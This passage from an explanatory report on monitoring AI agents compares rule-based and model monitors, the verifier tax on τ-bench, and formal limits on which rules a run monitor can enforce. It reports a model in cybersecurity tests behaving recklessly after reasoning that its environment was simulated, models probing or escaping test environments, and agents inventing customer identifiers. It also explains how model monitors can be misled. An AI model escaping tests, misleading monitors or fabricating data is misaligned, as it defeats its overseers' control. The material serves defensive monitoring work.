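The main advantage of a rule is that its result doesn't depend on how convincing the agent's explanation is. An operator can also test a rule before relying on it. Rules run quickly too, although only one of the systems that Dantas and colleagues reviewed has a reported figure for the time its checks add, which is in milliseconds.

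A model, however, can judge cases that no rule describes. Wang and colleagues cite deleting every temporary file in a project folder, which is safe or harmful depending on how the user works. A model could look at the project and the request before deciding. Kekatos and colleagues tested general rules on R-Judge, a collection of agent records in which most of the dangerous cases involve content, such as private information in an answer or unsafe advice. The rules fired on 23.6% of the unsafe records and 16.3% of the safe ones, so they barely helped to tell the two apart.

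A model monitor shares the weakness of the input filters described earlier, because it must interpret text written by an attacker or by the agent itself. Anthropic checked whether its monitors would have caught the incidents in its cybersecurity tests. One monitor reads a model's reasoning after the run and looks for sabotage and extreme recklessness. It would have caught every incident except the Mythos 5 one, which Anthropic considers the most worrying. It would have missed that one because it concluded from the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated and nobody was being harmed. The cyberattack classifiers that protect Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three main incidents, and the classifiers in auto mode would have blocked two.

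Anthropic's new live monitors reliably caught this kind of behaviour. The monitor for evaluations watches for a model that aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape it, or unexpectedly gets internet access. When it detects any of these, it blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

A likely reason for the different results is that the monitors were checking for different things. A model's actions show whether it is trying to leave its test environment, even if everything around it is simulated. But judging whether it is doing real harm requires knowing whether the environment is real, and Mythos 5's reasoning was wrong about that. The comparison somewhat favours the live monitors, since Anthropic built them after the incidents and knew what they had to catch.

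An operator can use both kinds of monitor and require both to agree:

allow ⇔ the rules allow the call ∧ the model monitor does not object

If every call must pass both a rule-based monitor and a model monitor, fooling the model monitor doesn't let through a call that the rules forbid. But false alarms add up, so if each monitor wrongly blocks 5% of harmless calls, together they may block up to 10%.

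### The verifier tax

Blocking every unsafe step does not guarantee that the agent finishes its task safely. Sah and colleagues studied this with two small open-weight models on τ-bench's airline and retail tasks. They compared a plain agent with one that had a planner and a verifier, and with a third whose verifier also had the written policy in its prompt. In each system, one model played all the roles. Each cell gives the share of tasks completed, then the share completed without breaking the policy:

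| Model and tasks | No verifier | Verifier | Verifier with policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7%, 0.0% | 25.3%, 0.7% | 23.3%, 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2%, 0.0% | 20.0%, 0.0% | 21.5%, 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7%, 0.7% | 26.0%, 5.3% | 25.3%, 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9%, 2.6% | 5.5%, 4.4% | 5.5%, 2.9% |

Sah and colleagues found that a verifier blocked up to 94% of forbidden proposals, yet agents almost never completed a task within the policy. They call the overhead of checking the "verifier tax". Agents with a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens as those without one.

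The table doesn't support Dantas and colleagues' claim that "Enforcement reduces" safe success. Safe success was just as rare without a verifier, and adding one didn't make it rarer in any row. The verifier added a lot of overhead and achieved little.

Most of the violations in the retail tasks involved invented identifiers. In one run without a verifier, a customer hesitated to share personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" at postcode 12345. The test system accepted this and opened an account, and the agent completed the task. Invented identifiers may also explain why nearly all of GPT-OSS-20B's successful runs still contained a violation even though a verifier blocked 94% of forbidden proposals. The verifier probably seldom detected them, while the researchers counted every one in their audit. Ordinary software could reject any identifier that didn't come from the user or an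 earlier tool result, and Sah and colleagues recommend this kind of check.

The agents also recovered poorly from problems during a run, especially when rejections and tool errors occurred together. They succeeded in 21.3% of runs with neither, 18.7% of runs with only rejections, and 7.7% of runs with both.

This study tested only two small models, and Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of its main finding as very low because nobody has replicated it. Two other guards, the airline gates and Agent-C, check explicit rules against recorded facts, and both raised the share of tasks that agents completed. Enforcement therefore doesn't have to reduce task completion. But the study shows why an operator should count the tasks completed within the policy as well as the actions blocked.

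### What a monitor of one run can enforce

Even a well-built monitor can't enforce some rules. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider considered monitors that watch a single run step by step and stop it if the next step would break the rule. He proved that such a monitor can enforce only rules of the form "this never happens", because it has no information about what the program will do later or what it would have done in other circumstances.

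His example is a rule that a program must never send a message after reading a file. The monitor needs to record only whether the program has read a file. It lets messages through until the first read, then stops the program at its next attempt to send one.

Rules of this kind have a definite point at which a run goes wrong. If σ is a run that breaks the rule, and σ[1..*i*] is its first *i* steps, then

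for some *i*, σ[1..*i*] followed by any further steps also breaks the rule

A monitor can detect a violation of the rule "never delete the last verified backup" when the agent deletes that backup. It can never detect a violation of "eventually report every failed backup", because the agent could always still send the report later.

Schneider notes that a rule about access to a resource takes the form that enforcement requires once it includes a maximum waiting time. Similarly, if an agent must report a failed backup within 24 hours, the monitor can tell when the time is up. But stopping the agent just before the deadline doesn't produce a report, and the monitor can't stop time from passing, so a rule can have this form and still be unenforceable.

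Rules about information flow fail for another reason. Suppose an agent reads a file of salaries and then emails a contractor the words "Report finished". The email leaks information about the salaries if the agent would have written a different message had they been different. The monitor can't check this because it observes only the message the agent wrote, not what the agent would have written in another run. Such a monitor also can't enforce a required average execution time, an example in *Science of Security Historical Perspective*, because the average depends on many runs.

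A monitor can instead enforce a stricter rule than the one the operator wants. "Never send a message after reading the salaries" prevents leaks through messages, but it also blocks every harmless message after that point. This is one reason agents complete less work under provenance labels, and a better-written monitor of the same kind would not recover the work lost this way. Schneider's limit doesn't cover software that analyses a whole program before it runs, so a plan written in advance, as in CaMeL, could in principle allow more precise rules.

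### Monitors that change what the agent does

Schneider's monitors can only stop a run. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, studied monitors that can also drop or add individual actions:

| Type of monitor | What it can do | Example with the backup agent |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation | Stop the run | End the session when the agent tries a forbidden deletion |
| Suppression | Also drop an action | Refuse the deletion and let the agent continue |
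| Insertion | Also add an action | Record each deletion in a log before it happens |
| Edit | Drop and add actions | Hold the deletion back and carry it out after verification |

Most guards for agents are suppression monitors, which refuse a call and let the agent try something else. An edit automaton can enforce some rules about what must happen. For example, it could close a file left open at the end of a session, which Agent-C can only report. Atomix does something similar with the emails it holds back.

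Ligatti and colleagues require a monitor to be sound, meaning that everything it lets through obeys the rule, and transparent, meaning that it doesn't change the effect of a run that already obeys the rule. A guard that refuses every call is sound but not transparent. A false alarm is a failure of transparency, so a proof that a guard never allows a forbidden action doesn't show how much legitimate work it will stop.

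A monitor that edits an agent's actions can't enforce every rule. It can hold back a deletion because the agent can usually carry on without it, but it can't hold back a database query whose result the agent needs for its next step. It can add only actions it can perform itself, so it can close a file but can't give the owner's consent. If the rule is that the owner must eventually review every deletion, no monitor can make the owner do so, but it can hold each deletion until the owner has reviewed it. The rule then becomes "never delete before the owner's review", which even a simple monitor can enforce.
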